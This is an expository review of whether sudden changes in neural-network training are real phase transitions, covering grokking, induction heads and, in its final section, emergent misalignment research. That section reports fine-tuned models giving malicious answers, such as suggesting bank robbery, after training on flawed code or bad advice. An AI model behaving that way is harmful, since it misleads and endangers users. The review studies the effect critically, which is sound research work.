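The primes run from 53 to 397, a factor of 7.5. This range was too short for Bi and colleagues to determine how fast the boundary sharpens. Their estimates of the exponent $a$, which sets that rate, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared. Over the whole range of primes, the transition window would shrink by a factor of 2.7 if $a$ were 0.5 and by a factor of more than 400 if it were 3.0. They also attempted a data collapse, but the deviations were far smaller than expected from the error bars. They took this as a sign of overfitting and left the exponents out of their conclusions.

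The network is kept fixed so that only the task changes, but the amount of training data relative to the network's size changes too. At $f = 0.4$, the training set grows from about 1,100 pairs to about 63,000, while the network's layers stay the same size. Memorizing gets much harder relative to the network's capacity, so part of the sharpening may come from the network running out of room to memorize. Bi and colleagues argue that the orderly results show capacity is not yet the bottleneck. The crossing point rises slightly, from 0.390 to 0.418, as one would expect if capacity were becoming the bottleneck, but the increase is too small compared with the first grid's spacing to prove anything.

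Training time is also fixed, at 40,000 steps of 512 pairs each. This is about 18,000 passes through the training set at $p = 53$ but only 325 at $p = 397$. Networks near the boundary are the slowest to generalize, so the cutoff can itself produce a threshold, at the fraction where networks typically take 40,000 steps to generalize.

The boundary near 0.4 is not a property of modular addition itself. The network of Nanda and colleagues generalized from 30 percent of the pairs at $p = 113$. Bi and colleagues also used this prime, and the boundary in those runs moved when they changed the weight decay.

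There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that a fixed critical fraction exists for large $p$. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer. Early in training, such a network behaves like a kernel method, which combines fixed features without learning new ones. They proved that in this regime the network needs at least a constant fraction of all the pairs to generalize. Once it leaves that regime, a suitably regularized network needs only about $p^{5/3}$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, which is a fraction that shrinks as about $p^{-1/3}$. Their experiments supported this scaling.

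If the boundary followed $p^{-1/3}$, a fraction of 0.50 at $p = 53$ would drop to 0.30 at $p = 251$. The transformer's crossings show no such decline. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different networks and the width can grow with $p$ in the theory. But anyone who repeats the experiment with wider networks may have to use $f\,p^{1/3}$ as the control parameter instead of $f$.

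### Accounts that measure something else

Several other groups have described grokking in terms from physics, and their conclusions appear to conflict. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, give a theory for a network with one layer of hidden neurons that square their inputs, a design taken from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). They assume that noisy training continues until the network reaches equilibrium, and they train on all the pairs, so there are no unseen pairs and no delayed generalization. The control parameter is the noise strength, and the order parameter is the amplitude of a Fourier wave in the weights of a single neuron.

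At high noise, this amplitude fluctuates around zero in every neuron. As the noise falls, a second state with a definite amplitude becomes equally favorable, which makes the transition first-order. For $p = 401$, the equations give a mixed phase between noise levels of about 0.227 and 0.175, in which some neurons carry a wave and others don't. The network's error falls by 30 percent across this interval. Rubin and colleagues obtained these figures by solving their equations numerically, with a penalty on large weights that they chose to make the problem tractable. They trained networks, in ensembles of 200, only on a polynomial.

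Bi and colleagues say their data do not show the coexistence that a first-order transition would imply. But they looked for two groups of seeds, while Rubin and colleagues predict two groups of neurons within each network. In a network with many neurons, the proportion carrying a wave would be nearly the same for every seed, so the seeds would form a single group. A histogram of amplitudes across neurons would test this prediction. The two papers' infinite limits also differ. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, the width grows as the fourth power of $p$, so doubling $p$ requires 16 times as many neurons, whereas Bi and colleagues keep the width at 128.

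Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reject the idea of a phase transition. They treat the parameters as particles and the training loss as energy. Memorization is then like cooling a liquid so fast that it freezes into a disordered glass, and generalization is like the glass slowly relaxing into a more stable state. They support this by estimating how many parameter settings belong to each kind of solution. According to the summary in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), generalizing solutions occupy a much larger volume than memorizing ones, and the number of accessible states does not collapse between memorization and generalization. On this view, no barrier separates the two, and generalization is delayed because ordinary training is slow to reach it.

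Longer training could distinguish the glass account from the finite-size account. If every run gets ten times as many steps, a boundary caused by slow relaxation should move to smaller fractions, while a transition between final states should stay where it is. Bi and colleagues think a transition explains shared crossings more naturally than a general slowdown does, but they tested only one training length.

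### Avalanches and renormalization

Two studies from April 2026 look at gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) assigns the parameters to the nodes of a random graph. Any parameter whose gradient is among the largest 10 percent passes part of it to its neighbors, which may push them over the threshold too. The size of an avalanche is the total number of these events. The largest avalanche grows with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^D$, and purely random gradients give $D \approx 1$.

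The first study trains networks of eight widths on XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. It finds that $D$ rises from 0.90 to 1.20 as they learn. XOR has only four input patterns, and the networks train on all of them, so delayed generalization can't occur. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) applies the method to transformers of six widths trained on addition modulo 59. In this case, $D$ falls from 1.12 before generalization to 0.92 after it.

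The exponent crosses 1 from opposite directions, which Wang interprets as attraction to a shared critical point. A simpler reading is that the exponent is on one side of 1 before learning and on the other side after. The crossing appears only when each run's time axis is aligned to when that run generalized, not in absolute time. Aligning runs this way will make almost any before-and-after difference appear at the moment of generalization.

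The exponent $D$ is also only 0.12 away from 1 before generalization and 0.08 after. These distances are smaller than the largest difference in Wang's control for modular addition, where $D$ differed by up to 0.14 between runs in which the avalanches altered the training updates and runs in which they didn't. $D$ did stay above 1 in runs that never generalized, so it may be a useful warning sign. But it can't serve as the order parameter of a finite-size test, because computing it at any moment already uses all the network sizes and leaves none for checking whether the change sharpens.

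In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues draw on renormalization, a method from physics that merges neighboring parts of a system into blocks and compares the interactions between blocks with those between the parts. Near a continuous transition, this comparison yields the critical exponents. Chen and colleagues trained 30 networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They treated the training epoch as an inverse temperature, weight decay as a magnetic field and the sum of the squared weights as the order parameter.

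Neurons have no positions, so the researchers arranged them in a line by how strongly pairs interact in the loss, then merged adjacent pairs and compared the average interactions before and after merging. This gave five exponents, which agreed with direct measurements to within 1 to 10 percent.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of merging from 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but three of them carry about 90 percent of the statistical weight. The direct fits for three of the exponents use separate stretches of training, each covering only about a threefold range of distance from the critical epoch. They also chose the critical epoch themselves, setting it at 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, although the variance of their order parameter peaks at 118.

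The squared weights are also a questionable order parameter because they are nonzero on both sides of the transition and may not be essential to generalization. A conference summary of *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* describes an experimental optimizer that removes the delay and finds generalizing solutions with large weights.

A separate set of 350 runs over seven moduli is more informative. The epoch at which a run reaches 50 percent test accuracy varies less between runs as $p$ grows, with a relative spread that falls roughly as $p^{-0.7}$. The curves of test accuracy against time also collapse after rescaling with a similar exponent, so the rise gets sharper relative to the time it takes to arrive. This is real evidence of sharpening in time. But Chen and colleagues align the curves at each modulus's own average epoch before rescaling, and the collapse is in accuracy,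 not in the weights or the circuit.

These studies share a subject but vary different things:

| Study | What changes | What measures size | What the researchers track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Training time | Nothing (one modulus in the main analysis) | Loss with and without the circuit's frequencies |
| Bi and colleagues | Fraction of pairs used for training | $p$, at fixed width | Concentration of activations at the end of training |
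| Rubin and colleagues | Noise, at equilibrium | $p$, with width growing as $p^4$ | Wave amplitude in single neurons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training loss, treated as energy | Nothing | Number of parameter settings |
| Wang | Time relative to generalization | Number of parameters | Growth exponent of gradient avalanches |
| Chen and colleagues | Training time and weight decay | $p$, at fixed width | Sum of squared weights |

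Most of these results can therefore hold at once. A circuit can grow smoothly over thousands of epochs in every run that generalizes, as Nanda and colleagues found, while the fraction of data that separates runs that generalize from those that don't becomes more sharply defined as $p$ grows.

The delay may not persist in larger systems. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) reports 90 runs of a transformer about as wide as the one Bi and colleagues used. When its networks had just memorized their training pairs, they were already right on about 38 percent of unseen pairs for moduli between 23 and 41, and on 76 percent for $p = 97$. In these data, the gap between memorizing and generalizing, which "grokking" originally referred to, shrinks as the task gets larger. The paper nevertheless assigns grokking to a known family of physical transitions because a standard S-shaped curve describes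 it.

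## Induction heads: abrupt formation during training

Language models learning to predict ordinary text go through a change comparably sudden to the one in networks trained only on modular addition, and in both cases researchers know which circuit forms. In language models, the main part of this circuit is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text now reads "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. The same rule applies to any pair of words, so it works even for pairs that never occurred in the training data.

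### A circuit in two steps

To predict "Dursley" after the second "Mrs", a head has to attend to the position just after the first "Mrs". But a head compares two positions using only the information stored at them, and the token "Dursley" alone doesn't indicate which token came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also holds information about "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions where this copied information matches the current token and raises the logits of the tokens at those positions.

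The circuit therefore needs at least two layers in an ordinary transformer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a check of this account by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. In two-layer models, his group replaced the previous-token head's attention with the exact rule "always attend to the previous token" and recovered 99 percent of the head's effect on the loss. Replacing the induction head with a simple matching rule recovered about 65 percent, so real induction heads do more than this rule describes.

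Olsson and colleagues could not take large models apart in this way, so they detected the heads by their behavior on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. Because the tokens were random, a head couldn't succeed by knowing which words usually go together. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sequence. A head is classified as an induction head if it scores high on both measures.

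The prefix-matching score is continuous and measures attention inside the network, but it can still make an induction head's formation look more sudden than it is. An attention weight, like the probability of a correct digit in a sum, follows an S-shaped curve when the pre-softmax score behind it grows at a constant rate.

### The change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run each. The small ones had one to six layers, and some had only attention layers. The six larger ones had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. To measure how well a model uses earlier text, the team calculated the difference between its loss on the 500th token of a passage and its loss on the 50th, which they call the in-context learning score.

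In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, and the loss fell more steeply than before or after, which made a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

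A metric artifact can't explain the bump, because the loss has no pass/fail threshold. The change also made some predictions worse, as one would expect if copying had caused it. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but this does not prove that one causes the other. In the small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads and found that almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this experiment on the larger models, for which they had only about 15 snapshots per run. They note that other mechanisms may form at the same time, for example if that is when a network first learns to combine heads from different layers.

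A change to the architecture gave stronger evidence. When a head compares positions, each position $j$ offers a list of numbers called its key, $k_j$. Olsson and colleagues let every head mix the key of each token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma\,k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. This makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. The result also answers a worry about the training schedule. In the small models the change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still increasing until 1.5 billion. The smeared-key models followed the same schedule and still changed earlier, so the schedule alone did not fix the date.

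This abrupt change occurs over training time, not with increasing model size. A 13-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one go through it after a similar number of training tokens and end up with about the same in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues liken the change to grokking because it happens as a model trains. Size matters only in that an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers, and smeared keys remove even that requirement. If every model had at least two layers and enough training, a plot against parameter count would show no threshold for induction heads.

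The change is also less abrupt than it looks in a plot of a whole run. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is as long as all the training before it. It looks like a step because it covers only 1 or 2 percent of a large model's run.

### Why parts that need each other appear suddenly

A previous-token head does nothing for induction until another head uses its output, and the matching step has nothing to match until the previous-token head works. Suppose the two parts have strengths $a$ and $b$, the strength of the circuit is the product $u = ab$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. Gradient descent then changes each part at a rate that depends on the other:

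$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab).$$

While both are small, improving either one barely lowers the loss, so both grow slowly. If they start out equal, $u$ obeys $du/dt = 2u(1-u)$. With time measured in units half as long, this becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u), \qquad u(0)=\varepsilon,$$

and the solution is

$$u(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (1/\varepsilon - 1)\,e^{-t}}.$$

The circuit reaches half strength at $t = \ln(1/\varepsilon - 1)$. It reaches 10 percent 2.2 time units earlier and 90 percent 2.2 units later. The rise therefore always takes about 4.4 units, while the wait before it grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$:

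| Starting strength $\varepsilon$ | Wait until 10 percent | Rise from 10 to 90 percent | Rise as a share of the time to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 65% |
| 0.001 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 48% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 11.6 | 4.4 | 27% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 25.4 | 4.4 | 15% |

Through most of the wait, $u$ grows at a constant percentage rate, so it would follow a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis. Nothing special happens when the circuit seems to appear, and the rise looks like a step only because it is short compared with the wait.

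In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held selected activations fixed throughout training and identified three subcircuits that interact to produce the heads. Having more parts can make the wait much longer relative to the rise. If the circuit's strength is a product of three equal parts and starts at one in a million, the same calculation gives a wait about 49 times as long as the rise, compared with 2.6 times for two parts. Real subcircuits need not combine by simple multiplication, but the smeared-key experiment fits this kind of account, because the wait became shorter when the network no longer had to build one of the parts.

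Whether such growth counts as a transition depends on how it changes as the system gets larger. The rise never sharpens in time units, so by that measure it is a crossover. As a fraction of the wait before it, however, its width is about $4.4/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the starting strength. This width shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, and the curve becomes a true step in that limit. A claim of a transition would therefore need a size variable that drives $\varepsilon$ toward zero.

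The rise might sharpen with the width of the network. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a squared overlap of about $1/d$, so $\varepsilon$ might also fall as $1/d$. Between widths of 512 and 5,120, the range of Olsson and colleagues' larger models, the duration of the rise would then shrink from 70 to 51 percent of the time to half strength. Those models have too few snapshots to reveal a difference of that size. Olsson and colleagues call the event a "phase change" by analogy with melting ice, which is a reasonable description, but their data do not show that the rise sharpens with any measure of size.

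### What sets the onset

The growth equation can't predict when induction heads will form in a real model, because nobody knows the model's $\varepsilon$ or how many training steps make up one unit of time. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked instead for a rule that predicts the onset from the training settings. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text, with batch sizes $B$ (sequences per training update) from 4 to 512 and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048. They fitted three straight segments to the highest prefix-matching score in each run and took the first bend as the onset. With six already trained Pythia models added, they had 35 models in which induction heads formed.

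The number of updates before the onset was approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens before the onset is

$$N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Doubling the batch size therefore makes the onset 23 percent earlier in updates but 55 percent later in tokens. Larger batches can appear to help or hurt in the same runs, depending on whether the plot's horizontal axis shows updates or tokens.

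Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both quantities contain the factor $BC$, which varied by more than a thousandfold. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit, where the formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance. That is still good for a rule with three constants. In six settings repeated with three seeds each, the onset varied by only about 2 to 16 percent (one standard deviation).

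Adding model size did not improve the formula across models with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than Olsson and colleagues had that the onset depends on training rather than size.

The constant $e^{13.26}$ probably doesn't apply to every training recipe. Olsson and colleagues' small models had a context of 8,192 tokens and used about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch size of roughly 128. The formula predicts onset near 0.4 billion tokens for these models, well before the observed change at 1 to 3 billion. Their context size is outside the range of the fit, and the formula has no term for the learning rate.

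The training text matters too, mainly because it determines how often copying helps. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contain a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher. The onset also tended to come earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the growth equation, a larger benefit from copying would shorten the wait before the rise and the rise itself by the same factor, so a clear effect on only the rise suggests that the equation is incomplete.

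In another experiment, they generated text with two adjustable properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage, and reliability is the probability that such a token is followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, induction heads formed when both were high enough, with a boundary at roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

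At a frequency of 0.1 the boundary is at a reliability of 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.01 it is at 0.89.

This experiment comes closer to a physicist's design, because it varies a control parameter and records the state at the end of training. But the boundary isn't sharp, since the final prefix-matching score in the fitted curve rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as reliability increases by a factor of 2.3. The experiment also covers only one model size and one training length, a billion tokens. Longer training might move the boundary, as with the critical data fraction in Bi and colleagues' study of modular addition.

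The choice of score also changed when induction heads appeared to form. Accuracy on repeated sequences improved later than the other measures because, like exact match in arithmetic, it gives no partial credit.

### Checkpoints, axes and cut-offs

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads much further into training in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that give much of their attention to the first token of a text whatever it contains.

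In OLMo, 7.4 percent of heads were sinks at one checkpoint and 70.3 percent at the next. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and describes the rise in the other two models as gradual. But the two OLMo checkpoints lie at 117 and 264 billion tokens, so the model read 147 billion tokens in between. The steepness depends on the horizontal axis:

| Model | Interval, in billions of tokens | Share of heads that are sinks | Percentage points per billion tokens | Percentage points per doubling of tokens |
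|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 to 80 | 10.9% to 46.1% | 0.48 | 10 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 to 104 | 3.5% to 42.2% | 0.46 | 16 |
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | 7.4% to 70.3% | 0.43 | 54 |

The "jump" in OLMo was slightly slower per billion tokens than the two "ramps". It looks sharper on a logarithmic axis because it came later in training, when each doubling covers far more tokens. A change that takes 10 billion tokens spans a full doubling if it starts at 10 billion, but only about a seventh of one if it starts at 100 billion. The logarithmic axis is still valid for showing how long a change took relative to the training before it. OLMo's change was the sharpest by that measure, but neither axis gives evidence of a discontinuity.

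The average rate between two checkpoints can also hide a much faster change. The 63-point rise might have happened within a single billion tokens or evenly over the whole interval. Xu acknowledges that finer checkpoints could make the rise look sharper or smoother. Those checkpoints may already exist. Xu describes the two checkpoints as adjacent published checkpoints, but they are 70,000 steps apart, and Aoyama and colleagues say that OLMo's developers release a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. If that is true of this version, anyone could settle the question without training a new model.

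The same problem affects Olsson and colleagues' larger models, which have snapshots at each doubling of the number of training steps. In most of them, nearly the whole change falls between two consecutive snapshots, at about 2.1 billion and 4.3 billion tokens. The case for a rapid but continuous rise rests on the small models, which have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens.

Cut-offs also create steps. Xu computes a head's selectivity by dividing its attention to a target position by its average attention to other positions. He classes a head as a sink if its selectivity for the first token exceeds 30 and is higher than for any other pattern. This cut-off is fairly easy to reach, since with 250 other positions it corresponds to about 11 percent of a head's attention. Suppose all the heads have selectivities between 16 and 29, so none is classed as a sink. If every head then doubles its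 selectivity, all of them are classed as sinks, although no head has changed abruptly. Plotting the average attention to the first token would avoid this problem.

Combining a cut-off with sparse checkpoints can distort estimates of when induction heads form. Xu dates Pythia's induction circuit to about 6 billion tokens, the first checkpoint in his main set where at least three heads have a selectivity of 50 or more. The previous checkpoint in that set is at 1.1 billion. In a separate check of background noise, he found that one head already had a selectivity of 125 at about 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives an onset of about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia.

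Xu's main conclusion, that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in OLMo and OLMoE, needs the same care. It compares the point at which three heads pass the induction cut-off with the point at which half of all heads are sinks. In OLMoE, both kinds of head are present at the first available checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so the order in which they began can't be determined from the data. In OLMo, the counts include no sinks through 52 billion tokens, well after the induction heads appear, although the paper elsewhere dates the first sink to 10 billion. There is good evidence that sinks keep spreading long after the induction circuit has reached its full size, which makes these two separate processes, but weaker evidence about which starts first.

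### The same ability with different heads

Induction persists after it forms, but the heads that perform it change. Xu compared the heads that passed the cut-off when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. With other cut-offs between 30 and 100, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

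These circuits have only three to six heads, so replacing one or two changes the overlap greatly. In OLMo, no head dropped out, and the overlap is low only because others joined later. The changes in the other two models are too large to be heads drifting across the cut-off. The selectivities of OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

Xu removed some of these heads to check whether they had stopped contributing. Three early induction heads in Pythia had turned into sinks. Removing them soon after the circuit formed lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points, while removing them at the end of training had no measurable effect. In OLMoE, the head whose selectivity fell from 156 to 1 had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large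 loss given that the models' final accuracy on this test was only about 4 to 5 percent. The head apparently still helped the circuit find earlier occurrences, although it no longer met the cut-off for an induction head.

These results come from one training run per model, so they can't show how often such changes happen. But a researcher who follows a single head may see induction appear suddenly and later vanish while the model's ability to copy hardly changes. A claim about the circuit therefore needs an order parameter that combines all the contributing heads, including any that have changed roles.

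## Fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to give it a skill or a style. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered that its effects can spread far beyond those examples. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on code with security flaws, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from wrong advice on eight subjects, with three seeds per dataset, but not from correct advice. A GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

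"Emergent" here refers to how broad the effect is, not how quickly it appears. Two other papers from 2025 are the main sources for the claim that the effect appears abruptly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a sudden change in the parameters that fine-tuning adds. Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, looked for one in the model's outputs.

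### Counting harmful answers

Most studies ask the model eight open-ended questions many times each. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

These cut-offs can create a metric artifact. Suppose alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the mean falls steadily from 75 to 60, 45 and 30. The share of answers below 30 then rises from 0.1 percent to 2, 16 and 50 percent. If each answer is instead either harmless or plainly vicious, the cut-off hardly matters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) objects that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure. That is true, but the mean of the judge's scores at least doesn't depend on a cut-off.

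### The direction that one adapter learns

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. At rank 1, the smallest possible, a matrix $W$ that acts on an input $x$ now produces

$$Wx + s\,(A\cdot x)\,B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are learned vectors and $s$ is a constant. $A$ sets how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and $B$ is the direction it adds to the model's activations. Training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values.

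Turner and colleagues wrote training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and used them on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment, so they could follow the learned change through one vector. At each training step $t$ they compared where $B$ had been five steps earlier with where it would be five steps later:

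$$r_t = \cos\angle\big(B_{t-5}-B_t,\;\; B_{t+5}-B_t\big).$$

The value of $r_t$ is −1 if training moves $B$ in a straight line, 0 if the path turns at a right angle, and +1 if it reverses. So the "rotation" in this work is a bend in the path that $B$ takes during training. Turner and colleagues found a sharp bend within a few steps, along with a peak in the gradient norm, which is large when a small change in the parameters would lower the loss a lot.

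The adapter was not yet strong enough at that point to produce the harmful behavior. The researchers therefore multiplied it by a constant when they tested the checkpoints, which made misaligned answers visible. They suggest that the bend sets the harmful direction and that later training lengthens $B$ until the behavior appears without this scaling.

Of these measurements, only the path of $B$ describes the mechanism, or at least the parameters that carry it. The gradient norm describes the training process, and the share of misaligned answers describes the model's outputs. With a multiplied adapter, those outputs come from a model that never existed during training.

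Multiplying the adapter also makes the behavioral change look steeper. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer start at −5 and increase by the adapter's strength, which rises steadily from 0 to 2 during the run. The share of harmful answers then rises from 0.7 to 5 percent. If the adapter is multiplied by five, the log-odds rise from −5 to +5 and the share rises from 0.7 to 99 percent, going from 10 to 90 percent in less than half the run. Multiplying the adapter is a good way to detect a direction early, but it causes part of the sharpness in the result.

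### Ordinary causes of a bend and a peak

The bend measure can rise even when the path of $B$ hasn't turned. Each five-step displacement of $B$ consists of steady movement plus noise from the random choice of examples. If $q$ is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the steady movement, then $r_t$ is about $-1/(1+q)$ on a perfectly straight path. It is −0.5 when the two lengths are equal, and it approaches 0, the value for a right-angled turn, if the steady movement pauses. Rao and colleagues discarded steps with very small displacements to reduce this problem.

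The five-step window also affects which turns are visible. A right-angled turn spread evenly over 100 steps gives an $r_t$ of −0.997, barely different from the value for a straight line. An instantaneous turn gives a peak about ten steps wide, so the width of a peak can't show how sudden a fast turn was.

A peak in the gradient norm is even less surprising. An adapter is a product of two parts, like the circuit in the growth equation for induction heads. When the two parts are equal, that equation gives a gradient norm of $\sqrt{2u}\,(1-u)$ at circuit strength $u$. The norm is small at the start, peaks at $u = 1/3$ and falls to zero as the circuit is completed, without any discontinuity. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a similar sequence in real adapters, with a plateau of small gradients near the starting point and larger gradients later.

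Smooth training dynamics can also produce a change of direction before any change in results. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) analyzes adapters on matrix factorization, a far simpler problem than language. From a small random start, the adapter first lines up with the direction the new task requires, and the loss falls substantially only afterwards. The first stage lasts longer for smaller starting values, but only logarithmically, as with the wait before induction heads form.

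Learning-rate warm-up is another possible cause. Many training recipes gradually increase the size of the updates at the start, which could change when a bend or peak appears. A warm-up of a few steps would end long before step 200, where Rao and colleagues saw a bend in their own run. Warm-up could matter more in *Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026), which tested a 7-billion-parameter model every two steps and found that malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16 when the model was trained on bad medical data.

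One test is to repeat a run with several warm-up lengths and see whether the bend moves with them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled. No schedule gave clearly better behavior at an equal or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell, roughly with the logarithm of the loss. If that also holds within a run, an abrupt change in behavior may only mean that the loss fell quickly at that point.

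### Comparing outputs before and after a step

Arnold and Lörch used a detector that doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, had developed it a year earlier. They draw a line between two checkpoints, sample texts from one or more checkpoints on each side, and calculate how well an ideal observer could tell which side a text $x$ came from:

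$$D = \big\langle\, 2\,P(\text{correct side}\mid x) - 1 \,\big\rangle.$$

The average is over texts from both sides. $D$ is 0 if the two sides produce the same distribution of texts and 1 if every text could have come from only one side. Computing $D$ as the line moves along the run gives a curve, and the method takes the curve's local maxima as transition points.

For a yes-or-no question, a change from 50 to 60 percent "yes" gives a $D$ of 0.01, and a change from 50 to 70 percent gives 0.04. For small changes, $D$ grows with the square of the change. A modest shift between two neighboring checkpoints therefore produces ten times the total $D$ of the same shift spread evenly over ten intervals, so the curve exaggerates how concentrated the change was. A maximum in the curve is also weak evidence of a transition, because any change that is not perfectly uniform is fastest at some point.

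Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that they define a phase transition loosely, as a sudden shift in qualitative behavior. When they varied how randomly a model picks its next word, one peak also appeared for a basic model that drew words by frequency alone. They consider this peak better described as a crossover. Some of the peaks they found during training came from single odd checkpoints, after which the outputs returned almost to what they had been.

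To find out what a peak consists of, Arnold and Lörch describe possible order parameters in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, and have a judge label the outputs for each one. They then divide the change in the labels by the change in the full texts to get each property's share of the change. A share can't exceed 100 percent, because labels derived from a text can't contain more information about its origin than the text does. The shares need not add up to 100 percent, because the properties overlap.

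*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total change and deteriorated last, after style and persona. Even this small share can matter, because the total includes every change in wording. If misaligned answers rise from zero to a share $m$, the labels alone give $D = m/(2-m)$. If the texts before and after are perfectly distinguishable, a 3 percent contribution corresponds to about 6 percent misaligned answers, which would be unacceptable in a chatbot. A large $D$ could also come from a harmless change of style.

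Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, notes that Arnold and Lörch found the behavioral change well after the gradient peak. The gradient norm measures how steep the training loss is at the current parameters, while the outputs depend on all the changes the adapter has accumulated so far. The gradient also comes from the training examples, but the harmful answers concern other subjects, where the adapter may need to be stronger before it changes what the model writes.

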